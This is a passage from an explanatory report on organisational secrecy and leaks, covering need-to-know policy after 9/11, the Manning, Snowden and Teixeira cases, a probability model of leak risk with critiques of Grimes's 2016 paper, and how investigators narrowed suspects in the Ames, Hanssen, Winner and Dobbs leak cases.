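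Groves's rule, read literally, would have allowed all of it, since people who handle enriched uranium need to know how to avoid an accident. But somebody had to recognise that need. The people at Los Alamos who understood neutrons did not know how Oak Ridge stored its boxes, and the workers who stacked the boxes had never heard of the danger, so they could not ask about it. Larch put two safety testers inside the Heron compartment for a similar reason.

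### From need-to-know to need-to-share

Sixty years later, the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the September 2001 attacks for the US government, raised this objection against the whole intelligence system. In its 2004 report, it argued that need-to-know rules assume someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. In January 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, held information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. Other agencies could have got it by asking, but none did. In other cases, information went out only through a restricted channel, or someone asked for it and the rules prevented an answer.

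The commission also blamed incentives. Officials risked prosecution or dismissal for sharing too much but faced no penalty for sharing too little. This argument is strong, but the claim about who needed what information is harder to weigh, because the commission already knew how the plot ended and could easily pick out the facts that mattered from the thousands that did not.

The commission called for a "need-to-share" culture but still wanted limits on access. It wanted agencies to separate each report's content from the sources and methods behind it, and to send the content out first in its most shareable form. Anyone who needed more detail could request it through the network, which would grant or refuse the request under set rules and record who had seen what. The controls would apply to each piece of data as well as to the network as a whole.

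A 2004 intelligence reform law required agencies to share information about terrorism, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The State Department's own project, Net-Centric Diplomacy, made its diplomatic cables available on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for secret material. A spokesperson told BBC News that this was a response to the lessons of 2001 and was meant for people with a legitimate need to know. But Federal News Network's *State database flaws possibly linked to WikiLeaks* (2011) reports that the database grew far beyond its purpose and could not detect unauthorised downloading. The government had adopted the sharing that the commission proposed, but left out most of the controls the commission wanted with it.

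### Manning

In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst at a base in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of military reports and State Department cables to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. Some of the cables, including one about a meeting with Icelandic officials, had nothing to do with Iraq.

There was hardly an access list for the cables. Witnesses at a December 2011 hearing in Manning's case said that nobody needed a password to read them and that no rule prohibited downloading them, according to eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach*. Manning's supervisors said she had no work reason for many of her searches. Yet one officer admitted that he had sent her and other analysts the link to the database because he thought the cables might help them analyse threats in Iraq. The reformers had wanted this kind of sharing, and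 it would have been sensible if the link had led only to cables about Iraq.

Teresa Takai, the Defense Department's chief information officer, told senators in 2011 that a review had found three weaknesses. Units in the field relied too much on discs and other removable media, responsibility for spotting insider threats was unclear, and the department had limited means of monitoring users, according to DVIDS, a military news service. A 2007 law already required audit and access controls on classified systems, according to Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened*. The department had begun installing them in the United States in 2008, but an official said the systems in Iraq were too "cobbled together" for the work to go as quickly there.

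The department then disabled copying to removable media on nearly 90 per cent of its classified computers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks*, the remaining machines would report each copy as it happened. The journalist Jared Serbu reported that the State Department's cables also came off SIPRNet, which ended both the risk and the sharing. A task force of the Markle Foundation, whose earlier work had shaped the 9/11 Commission's proposals, told the Senate that this was the wrong lesson and that wider sharing had helped security staff respond to new threats.

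More than twenty federal agencies reviewed over 740,000 pages to assess the damage. They concluded that the most significant effect would probably be on the lives of Afghans, Iraqis and other foreigners who had cooperated with the United States, according to BuzzFeed News' *Secret Government Report*. Access to the reports was so broad that almost any analyst could have exposed the sources in them.

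### Snowden

In October 2011 President Obama signed an executive order responding to the WikiLeaks breach. The order aimed to improve detection, tighten limits on removable media and strengthen oversight, according to the Markle Foundation. Nine months later Edward Snowden began copying documents in bulk from the NSA.

Snowden was a contractor who maintained computer systems at an NSA site in Hawaii. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so the NSA's alarms for unusual traffic did not go off when he copied files in bulk for himself. He used ordinary downloading tools that the NSA made available to administrators. The House Intelligence Committee says in its *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) that he also used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal drives, and that he got several colleagues to give him their login credentials. Snowden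 has denied tricking people out of passwords. Larch faced the same risk from its storage administrators.

People had chances to notice what Snowden was doing. A fellow administrator saw that his drive held far more than most and asked him why, and Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. In March 2013 he moved to another contractor as an analyst, with access to even more documents. His new desk lacked the computer setup he had been using to remove files, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old building after hours, though he had no work reason to go there.

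The intelligence agencies estimated that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents, of which the press had published or referred to less than 0.1% by August 2016. The House Intelligence Committee found that fairly simple changes would have greatly reduced the number or stopped him. The NSA could have set an alarm for misuse of the downloading tools, disabled removable media for staff who did not need it, and required a second person to approve each transfer. Three years after the leak, the NSA still had not finished four of its planned improvements, and Defense Department inspectors found that it had not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges.

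The committee's findings about Snowden's methods deserve more confidence than its picture of him as a disgruntled fabricator. The findings about his methods come largely from the NSA's own reconstruction, which is unflattering to the agency. But the committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and he and other critics reject its conclusions, as The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports.

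### Teixeira

Ten years later Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked documents from JWICS, a network for top-secret intelligence that Snowden had also used. Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence wing. From about February 2022 he typed out secret material for a Discord chat group, and around January 2023 he switched to posting photographs of documents. He pleaded guilty, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to fifteen years in prison.

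Teixeira needed access to JWICS to keep it running, but he did not need to read the intelligence on it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that many people in his unit no longer made this distinction and believed that anyone with the right clearance and a login could look at whatever they found. The unit encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. This made it awkward to ask a technician why he was reading intelligence.

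His colleagues still noticed him several times, but his login kept working throughout. In the summer of 2022 someone saw him viewing intelligence pages. In September a colleague caught him copying something onto a sticky note, and his superiors told him to shred it and to stop researching subjects he had no need to know about. Nobody checked what the note said or whether he shredded it. In October he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing, and his superiors again ordered him to stop. In January 2023 a colleague saw him doing it again.

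The unit wrote down three of these incidents, but security officials received only a much weakened version. The inspector general concluded that three people had deliberately withheld what they knew, and that some in the unit feared security staff might "overreact". If any of the three had spoken up, the leaks might have ended months earlier. Night shifts also made leaking easier, because technicians could be alone for hours and nobody monitored what they printed. The Air National Guard disciplined fifteen people, and the wing's commander lost his post, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

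### What one person could reveal

Where compartments existed, they limited how much a single person could give away, as the cases of Greenglass and Manning show. The journalist Alexa O'Brien notes in *Witness*, her record of evidence in the Manning case, that SIPRNet carried nothing above the level of secret. Manning could search it freely but could not find top-secret material there. Snowden and Teixeira worked on more sensitive networks with few internal barriers, and they took more sensitive material.

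Compartments gave little protection against a trusted person at the centre. Fuchs is the clearest case, and Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI later did great damage from similar positions. Groves could restrict the overall picture to himself and a few advisers because his secrets were on paper in separate safes. Computer networks have put the people who maintain them at the centre too. Neither Snowden nor Teixeira held an important position, which may be partly why nobody thought of their access as dangerous.

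All of these cases come from failures. When compartments work, they leave almost no trace, because nobody opens an inquiry when a disloyal clerk fails to find a document. The successes of sharing are nearly as hard to see, since an attack that analysts prevented by comparing notes may leave no visible sign. Some failures stay hidden too. The public did not learn about Hall's spying at Los Alamos for about fifty years, so a historian writing in 1980 would have undercounted the spies there.

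## How does the risk of a leak grow with the number of people who know?

Each additional person who knows a secret increases the risk of a leak. If people leak independently, a short formula describes how fast that risk grows. A company can use the formula to compare access lists, but not to work out how likely a particular secret is to leak, because that depends on the chance that any one person will leak it, which nobody has managed to measure.

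### The basic formula

Suppose that everyone who knows a secret has the same probability, p, of leaking it in any given year, and that nobody's behaviour affects anybody else's. One person then keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − p. Two people both keep it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n people all keep it for t years with probability (1 − p)^(nt). The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

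1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

Let p be 0.1%, an invented value meaning that on average one person in a thousand leaks each year. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5% if 50 people know the secret, 39% if 500 know it and 86% if 2,000 know it. This chance grows almost in proportion to the number of people while it is small, and flattens later only because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The expected number of leaks keeps rising in proportion, from one every twenty years with 50 people to two a year with 2,000.

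The number of people and the number of years affect the risk only through their product, n multiplied by t, which is the number of person-years. So fifty people keeping a secret for ten years run the same risk as 500 people keeping it for one. At the same p, the twelve people whom Larch approved to read the Heron method would carry a risk of 1.2% a year. Including the five administrators who could open the files without approval would raise it to 1.7%, and telling all 300 staff would raise it to 26%.

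### Splitting the secret

If the organisation divides the 500 people into ten compartments of 50, each holding one fragment of the secret, the chance that some fragment leaks within a year is still 39%, because each person is as likely to leak as before. But the chance that any given fragment leaks is only 5%. The organisation should expect as many leaks as before, but each will reveal less.

An outsider who wants the whole secret needs all ten fragments. The formula's estimate of the chance that all ten leak in the same year, less than one in a trillion, is not credible because it assumes that no single person can see everything. If five system administrators can read all ten fragments, the chance that one of them leaks them all is 0.5% a year. Larch would reduce its risk more by removing one administrator's access than by splitting the secret into twenty fragments.

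Splitting information into compartments also helps only if a fragment is worth much less than the whole. One compartment may contain all of an algorithmic insight that fits in two sentences, while the others hold routine engineering. The risk of a serious leak then depends on how many people know that insight.

### Grimes's estimate of p

The best-known attempt to measure p is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), by the physicist David Robert Grimes. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, by working out how soon somebody would have talked. He treats leaks as rare, independent events with a steady average rate (a Poisson process), and assumes that any single leak exposes everything. For a group of constant size, the chance of exposure by year t is 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^n is the chance of at least one leak in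 a year. When φ is small, this nearly matches the basic formula.

Grimes fitted the model to three secrets that had come out. Snowden exposed PRISM, an NSA programme for collecting internet communications. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed black men in Alabama who had syphilis, and withheld penicillin from them after doctors knew that it cured the disease. In the third case, FBI laboratory staff gave misleading forensic evidence for years while a colleague, Frederic Whitehurst, complained to his superiors in hundreds of letters. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and solved for p.

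| Case | People (Grimes's maximum) | Years hidden | p, as leaks per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest value, about four leaks per million person-years, because it most favours the conspirators. At that rate, 2,521 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure. (The paper's own table has 2,531, apparently a misprint.) The limit is 1,257 people for ten years and 125 for a century. The FBI value is sixty times higher, and using it in the same formula lowers the limits to 42 people for five years, 21 for ten and two for a century.

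Readers found a mistake within days. Grimes had also modelled groups that shrink as members die, and in his graph the chance that a secret had leaked by a given date rose and then fell. That is impossible, because a leaked secret can't become secret again. A reader posting as nmrqip, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), compared it to dead patients who "spring back into life". Grimes had put a changing number of people into an equation that works only for a fixed number, so he calculated the chance for each date as if the group had always been as small as it was on that date.

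Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the changing risk over time instead. In the original paper, the risk for a one-off event with participants aged 40 on average passed 5% at around 650 people. The corrected figure is about 1,328 people over ten years. The results for groups of constant size, including the limits of 2,521, 1,257 and 125, did not change.

They contain a smaller flaw, which the correction does not mention. Kloptdatwel (2016), a Dutch sceptics' website, pointed out in a footnote that Grimes uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks in a year. A chance cannot exceed one, so his model never averages more than one leak a year, however large the group. This hardly matters for a thousand people, but it does for the 411,000 who would supposedly have had to hide a faked moon landing. Grimes calculates that exposure would become 95% likely after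 3.7 years, whereas the basic formula gives about 1.8. Fixing the flaw would therefore strengthen his argument against such conspiracies.

### What three exposed secrets can show

The more serious objections concern p. All three secrets came out, and nobody knows how many similar ones did not. In the fullest critique, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) argues that we therefore cannot know what share of secrets come out. Grimes accepts that using only exposed cases may make his p too high.

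The large headcounts lower the estimate of p. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the entire staff of the NSA, and the 6,700 in the Tuskegee case come from the present-day officer corps of the whole Public Health Service. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thinks the number who knew about PRISM could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, p would be a hundred times higher. Grimes believes his generous headcounts outweigh the bias from using exposed cases, and he may be right, but nobody can check this without knowing the size of both errors.

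The dates are also open to dispute. Grimes counts the Tuskegee conspiracy from 1947, arguing that the study became unethical once penicillin was available. Hagen objects that the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting from 1932 would lengthen the period from 25 years to 40 and lower p to about 2.6 per million, below the figure Grimes presents as the conspirators' best case.

Even exact headcounts and dates would not help much, because each case supplies only one leak. If a group is exposed after six years, the 95% confidence interval for its average leak rate includes both one leak every two years and one every two centuries.

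Chris Bauch, who handled the paper for the journal, replied to critics that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defence, because Grimes wanted to show that enormous conspiracies would fail even if their members were extraordinarily discreet, and a very low p is the right choice for that purpose. Larch wants to know its actual risk, so using a deliberately low p would be dangerous.

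### Leaks that expose nothing, and leaks nobody sees

Grimes assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret, but Hagen shows that this was false in two of Grimes's own cases. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress took an interest, but little happened until Snowden produced documents seven years later. In the other case, a group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial denouncing the Tuskegee study to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and nothing came of it. Doctors had been publishing papers in medical journals throughout the study.

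Estimates of leak risk depend heavily on what counts as a leak. For the Manhattan Project, Grimes's rate implies fewer than two leaks from 130,000 people over three years, while the Army counted 1,500 or more cases. Grimes counts only leaks that reveal everything, and most of the Army's cases were probably loose talk that gave away very little.

A secret can also reach one adversary and stay hidden from everyone else. Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, kept its work from the public for about thirty years, although a Soviet agent had worked there. In Grimes's model that would count as three decades of success. The distinction matters even more for a company, because a rival that hears about Larch's training method can try it without the kind of proof a newspaper needs. Larch therefore needs at least two values of p, one for leaks to the public and one for leaks to a rival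 or a foreign state, and the second kind of leak may never appear in anyone's records.

### When people do not leak independently

The independence assumption fails most obviously when many people share a grievance. Suppose 500 people at a company know a secret, and p is 0.02% in each of nine calm years, then 0.82% in one year of layoffs and broken promises. The average is still 0.1%. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% in each calm year and 98% in the bad year, when about four leaks are expected. Averaged over the decade, the yearly risk is 18%, less than half the 39% that the basic formula gives, because most of the expected leaks fall in the same year.

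Several compartments are also more likely to leak together in the bad year. With ten groups of 50, the chance that a given fragment leaks rises from about 1% to 34%, so an attentive outsider might collect three or four fragments within months. Grimes noted a version of this problem: if a conspiracy got rid of its members quickly, the rest would probably panic, and p would rise. An employer that fires several people on suspicion of leaking could have the same effect on those who remain.

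People also differ in how likely they are to leak. If five of the 500 each have a 10% chance of leaking in a year and the other 495 would never leak, the average is again 0.1%, and the overall risk is 41%, close to the basic figure. But two groups of 50 drawn from the 500 can have very different risks. A group that includes none of the five has no risk, and one that includes two of them has a 19% risk.

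Turnover makes n larger than the number of names on the access list. If a project has 50 members and replaces ten of them each year, then after five years the list still has 50 names, but 100 people know the secret. If those who left are as likely to leak as those who stayed, the five-year risk is 31%, compared with 22% for the current members alone. Former staff may well be more likely to leak, since some of them now work for competitors who would benefit.

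Informal sharing adds people who are on no list, such as the colleague who heard about Larch's first method over lunch. A commenter on Kloptdatwel's article objected that Grimes considers groups that stay constant or shrink, whereas the number who know can grow because people tend to pass on anything important. If each of 50 members tells one friend, the number who know doubles, and the friends have signed no confidentiality agreement. The friends probably don't repeat most of what they hear, which limits the risk but also makes it harder to find out how many people know.

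### Why Larch cannot look up a value of p

Nobody seems to have published a well-founded estimate since 2016, though better data could have settled some of this. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, extended the model to a group that grows over time, using the rising number of COVID-19 publications to estimate how many researchers would have to be involved. He divided p from the 2016 paper by 52 to get a weekly figure, so the newer paper rests on the same three cases.

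American records of leaks to the press cover many more cases, and they suggest p changes sharply from year to year. When an agency thinks someone has criminally disclosed classified information, it can refer the case to the Justice Department. Agencies made 18 referrals in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which treats referrals as a rough guide to the number of separate leaks. Its 2019 figures show 120 in 2017, against an average of 39 a year from 2009 to 2016. The Intercept (2021) gives 88 for 2018 and 71 for 2019. The number of officials with access to secrets cannot have risen nearly sevenfold in two years. Some of the increase may have come from agencies becoming keener to report leaks, and a forecaster could not separate that from a change in how often people talked.

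Referrals also count leaks, whereas p concerns people. The FBI opened and closed 85 investigations of leaks to the media between September 2001 and February 2008, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that none reached prosecution. Without knowing who was responsible, we can't tell whether 85 officials each leaked once or a handful leaked repeatedly.

Companies publish even less. Apple's figure of 29 leakers caught in 2017 doesn't come with the number of people who knew each secret, so nobody can calculate p from it. The government's figures would not apply to a technology company either, because prison is a more remote threat there, people change jobs more often, and a competitor may pay very well for what they know.

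Larch could try to measure p from its own experience, but twelve people provide very little data. If Heron goes a full year without a leak, the standard 95% statistical test rules out only values of p above about 22%. To show that p was below 0.1%, Larch would need roughly 3,000 person-years without a leak, which would take twelve people 250 years. It would also have to be sure that it had noticed every leak.

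Comparisons of risk are more reliable than forecasts. As long as the risk is small, cutting an access list from 60 people to 12 reduces it about fivefold, and keeping the secret for half as long roughly halves it. These ratios hold whether p is one in a thousand or one in a million, so Larch can use them without knowing p, provided that the people it removes are about as likely to leak as the people it keeps. If it removes 48 careful engineers but keeps one executive who is much more likely to leak, the risk will hardly change.

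## How do investigators work out who could have leaked?

Investigators seldom have a record of the leak itself, so they start with a list of people who had access to the leaked information and look for reasons to rule them out. This can reduce hundreds of people to a handful, but it rarely identifies one person without other evidence. If the initial list omits the leaker, investigators can only end up with an innocent suspect or no suspect.

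### Drawing up the list

Investigators first need to establish what leaked. An article often contains details that appeared in only one version of a document, which lets investigators rule out people who saw only other versions. If the story about Larch's first method had repeated a mistake that the inventors corrected on 20 May, people who had seen only the corrected version would be unlikely sources.

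The period investigators check matters just as much. The leak must have happened after the information existed and before it became public, which can be a long time. Larch checked its log only for the fortnight before the article, so it would have missed someone who read the document in April and rang the reporter in May.

Investigators then list everyone who had access, using access lists, logs, email distribution lists and printer records, and add administrators, assistants and former staff. To find people who learned the secret informally, they have to ask staff whom they told. Staff will admit to discussing it over lunch only if they don't expect to lose their jobs for it, so an inquiry that begins with threats will probably produce a shorter and less accurate list.

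The US Justice Department has long asked agencies that report a leak to say which published statements are classified, whether they came from a particular document, how widely that document circulated, and whether the information was already public.

If several items have leaked, investigators can compare the lists of people who had access to each. They then look for evidence other than access, such as payments or contact with the recipient.

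### Comparing several leaks

Suppose 200 of Larch's 300 staff attend a meeting, and one of them tells a reporter what was said. Three more confidential items then leak from other projects. The leaker knew all three, but each of the other 199 attendees had a 30% chance of access to each item. If those chances are independent, the expected number of innocent people with access to everything leaked is 199 × 0.3^k after k further leaks. That is about 60 people after one more leak, 18 after two and 5 after three.

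Including the leaker, that leaves about six suspects. An investigator who chose one at random would be wrong about five times out of six. Even after five more leaks, there would be a 38% chance that at least one innocent person was still on every list.

Assuming independence usually overstates how quickly the list of suspects shrinks, because people who work together tend to see the same things. Suppose that 40 of the 199 innocent people belong to a central group that sees every confidential item, and that the others each have about a 12% chance of seeing any given item. The average is still 30%, so the first comparison gives the same result as before, but the number of suspects hardly falls after that.

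| Further leaks | Innocent people left if access is independent | Innocent people left if 40 see everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 199 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 18 | 42 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 |
| 4 | 2 | 40 |
| 5 | 0 or 1 | 40 |

More leaks of the same kind won't narrow down those 40 people. Larch would learn more from a leak of something few of them had reason to know about, such as a pay dispute in one small office.

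The method can fail more badly if there are two leakers. Suppose one disclosed the meeting and the second further item, and the other disclosed the first and third further items. If both had the same odds of access to everything else as their colleagues, investigators who assumed a single leaker would have about a 73% chance of clearing both. In that case, about five innocent people would still appear on every list.

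Incomplete lists cause a similar error. If each of the three later lists misses 5% of the people who knew the item, the leaker has a 14% chance of being missing from at least one. Keeping everyone who appears on at least two of the three lists would cut the chance of losing the leaker to under 1%, but it would leave about 43 innocent people instead of five. A sensible compromise is to repeat the comparison, leaving out a different leak each time. If the same few people could account for every leak except one, that leak may have a different source.

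### How the CIA reached Ames

In 1985 and 1986 the CIA lost almost all its agents in the Soviet Union. The main cause was Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in 1985. The CIA took almost nine years to catch him, and by then ten of the agents he and others betrayed had been executed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) explains why it took so long.

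In October 1986 the CIA gave four people the job of finding out what had gone wrong. They asked which offices had handled the lost cases and who in those offices had access, but they did not draw up a formal list of suspects. They also made no thorough study of the operations that had survived. Surviving operations can help to separate people with similar access. If one officer knew only operations that failed, and another knew those plus twenty that were still running, the first is a somewhat better suspect. (Only somewhat, because a spy may hold things back and the other side may leave some operations alone to protect him.)

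The team also had to deal with more than one leaker. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer, had already defected to the Soviet Union. By 1988 the CIA had counted 16 compromised agents. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, but he could not have known about the other six, so their exposure must have had another cause.

Meanwhile, the KGB tried to mislead the investigators. It spread the claim that Howard was to blame and made captured agents appear to be free. In 1988 it had one of its officers tell the CIA that five of the cases had failed because of mistakes by the agents or their CIA handlers. Analysts spent much of the next two years on this claim. A company is unlikely to face such an elaborate deception, but a reporter may well disguise where a story came from.

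A joint CIA and FBI team formed in 1991 identified 198 CIA employees with access to the compromised cases and selected 29, including Ames, for priority attention. Members admitted that the selection was more art than science. The CIA members, who knew many of the people involved, concentrated on problem officers and people who gave them bad "vibes", while the FBI members relied mostly on access. Ames was on everyone's list, but some investigators suspected other people more. The team's final report in March 1993 still listed about 40 people with access, so comparing cases had not isolated him.

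Ames's finances pointed to him. In November 1989 a colleague reported that he seemed to be living beyond his means. An investigator found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no record of a mortgage and had made three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the inquiry.

Ames said that his money came from his wife's family in Colombia, and the CIA had recently seen a similar explanation prove true. The same investigator had spent a year looking into another employee who was living far beyond their salary, and the money had come from a spouse's inheritance. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Colombia reported, on very limited information, that her family was well off, and the inquiry into Ames stalled again.

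In 1992 the team obtained Ames's bank records, which showed that many deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet embassy official. This was far stronger evidence than his wealth alone, because rich in-laws could explain a large bank balance but not the timing of the deposits. However, Ames was the only one of the 29 whose finances the team examined, so it did not know how many of the others would also have looked odd. The FBI opened a full investigation in 1993, found notes about secret meetings in his rubbish and on his home computer, and arrested him in February 1994.

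### The wrong suspect before Hanssen

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Soviet and later Russian intelligence on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. In October 1985 he betrayed Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, two KGB officers who were secretly working for the FBI. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had already betrayed both of them in June. Catching Ames explained how the KGB could have learned about the two men, but it did not show that he was the only person who had betrayed them.

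When the FBI learned in 1986 that the KGB had arrested the two men, it formed a six-person task force to find out why. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), the task force could not establish which FBI employees had known about the two cases, because the bureau kept poor records and ignored its need-to-know rules. The task force therefore investigated no FBI employees, and in 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. The joint team's 1993 report listed about 40 CIA employees with access but included no comparable list for the FBI.

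After Ames's arrest, the FBI looked for another, reportedly more damaging spy and decided early on that he worked for the CIA. It settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer whom the inspector general's summary does not name. The inspector general thought this choice of lead suspect was understandable given the evidence available at the time. An extensive investigation then produced no conclusive evidence, but the squad in charge still became convinced that Kelley was guilty.

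The investigators focused on Kelley partly because some of his behaviour looked suspicious and partly because they believed his name had emerged from an objective, scientific process. A careful process of elimination can make the last remaining name seem more credible than it is, because people forget how doubtful the first list was. Several senior managers had serious doubts about Kelley, but the FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that expressed none. During this search, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until late 2000, when it received information identifying Hanssen. It later exonerated Kelley.

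Meanwhile, Hanssen was following the investigation. He came across it on the FBI's computer system in spring 1999 and had the CIA suspect's name within a day. He also repeatedly searched the system for his own name and address, and for the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The system could record such searches, but the FBI did not review the records unless someone had already made an allegation. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have identified him as worth investigating. If investigators review access logs, they can find new suspects as well as help eliminate existing ones.

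### Six people who printed a report

Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was much easier to identify. In May 2017 The Intercept, a news site, obtained a classified NSA report about Russian hacking and showed a copy to the government. According to an FBI affidavit filed that June, the pages appeared to have creases, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. An internal audit showed that six people had printed it. A check of their work computers found that one of them, Winner, had exchanged emails with the news site.

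Those emails were weak evidence, since Winner had apparently just asked for podcast transcripts, but they could still be useful because there were only six suspects. Suppose that one in 50 innocent employees had emailed the site for ordinary reasons. The chance of finding at least one such person would be about 10% among five innocent suspects, but about 80% among 81, which would make the clue almost worthless. The FBI soon had stronger evidence, because Winner admitted leaking the report when agents questioned her. A court later sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

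### The 82 people with access to the Dobbs draft

On 2 May 2022, the news organisation Politico published the draft of the US Supreme Court's decision in Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. The court's marshal, who is responsible for its security, led the investigation. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Statement of the Court Concerning the Leak Investigation* (2023), which includes her report, states that 82 employees had access to the draft, in addition to the nine justices.

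The first 70 people received the document by email on 10 February, and eight more did so in March. Another two opened it electronically by other means, and two had access only to paper copies. At least 34 people had printed it, many of them more than once. In the Winner case, checking who had printed the document narrowed the list to six people. Here, the same check would have removed fewer than 50 names, and ruling those people out would have been unsafe because any of them could have picked up a colleague's copy.

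The records were too poor to help much. Some network printers kept almost no logs. Many other printers were each connected directly to a single computer and stored only their last 60 jobs, though the draft had circulated for nearly twelve weeks before Politico published it. Investigators collected the logs of 46 of these local printers and found nothing relevant. They found no sign that anyone had emailed the draft outside the court or copied it to a portable drive, but could not rule out either.

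Investigators carried out 126 interviews with 97 employees, all of whom denied leaking the draft. They also checked phone records, legal research histories and connections with reporters. Employees signed sworn statements, and some admitted telling their spouses about the draft or the vote. An unknown number of other people could therefore have revealed the result, though not necessarily supplied the document. The marshal could not show that any particular person was more likely than not to be responsible, a standard known as the preponderance of the evidence. She also could not rule out an accident, such as somebody leaving a copy in a public place.

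Only one leak of this draft was known, so the marshal had nothing to compare it with. Motive did not narrow the list much either, because some people think a liberal leaked the draft to derail the decision, while others think a conservative leaked it to stop justices in the majority from changing their minds. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the draft, has said he has "a pretty good idea who is responsible" but not enough proof to name the person.

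The treatment of the justices drew criticism. The marshal spoke to all nine. She had asked the employees to swear that they were not the source, but Dallas notes in *Will the mystery of the Dobbs leak ever be solved?* that she did not ask the justices to do so. Investigators therefore had less evidence for ruling out nine people who had certainly seen the draft, though this does not suggest that a justice leaked it.

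The search has since restarted. In November 2026, *DOJ launches criminal probe into Supreme Court leak* (Price, Spunt and colleagues, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Justice Department had begun a criminal investigation. Prosecutors have issued grand jury subpoenas for testimony, according to a New York Times report summarised in Fernández's *Trump's DOJ looking at criminal investigation over Supreme Court abortion ruling leak*. The five-year limit on some possible charges expires in spring 2027. No federal law specifically bans leaking a Supreme Court draft, so prosecutors may have to rely on broader offences such as theft of government property or lying to the court's investigators.

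### Testing everyone

An organisation with a long list of suspects may be tempted to give them all a polygraph test. The polygraph, or lie detector, records physical reactions such as breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The CIA tested Ames in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying, and passed him both times. On the first day of the 1991 test, he reacted to a question about hiding contacts with foreigners. The examiner called him back a few days later, when someone else tested him and passed him. Passing made the team looking for the spy less suspicious of him.

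The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph. After Ames's arrest, managers in its national security division proposed random tests, but the FBI's most senior officials refused, largely because they worried that innocent people would fail.

A 2003 National Research Council report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, illustrates the trade-off in polygraph screening with a hypothetical organisation of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The example assumes a polygraph more accurate than screening tests are likely to be in practice. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 innocent people also fail, so only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If examiners require a much stronger reaction before they fail anyone, only 39 innocent people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

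The polygraph does badly here mainly because spies are so rare. Suppose Larch compared its leaks and narrowed the suspects to six people, one of whom was the leaker. If it gave all six the more sensitive version of the test, anyone who failed would have about an even chance of being the leaker. Narrowing the list first makes the result far more informative, although even odds are still a poor reason to fire someone. US law prevents most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff, but the same arithmetic applies to software that flags suspicious behaviour.

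Hanssen said that a serious requirement to disclose his finances would have deterred him more than any other security measure. Such a requirement would also cast suspicion on some innocent people. The CIA removed one employee's access to sensitive operations because of an inheritance, even though the money was legitimate.

### From suspicion to prosecution

Few government leak inquiries reach court. Justice Department figures show that from 2005 to 2009 intelligence agencies made 183 referrals, the FBI opened 26 investigations, and investigators identified 14 suspects. Pozen counted only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media up to 2013, and concludes that the chance of prosecution has been close to zero.

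Without matching figures for investigations and suspects, the 279 referrals from 2017 to 2019 do not show whether investigators had become better at finding leakers. Winner was one of the few people charged over leaks from those years.

These numbers don't measure how often investigators identify the leaker. The government may know who leaked something but lack evidence it can use in court, or not want to reveal more secrets at a trial. A company can often dismiss someone on much weaker evidence than a prosecutor would need. An employee at Larch may therefore be more likely than an official in Washington to face consequences, and to face them by mistake.

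### OpenAI's reported search tool

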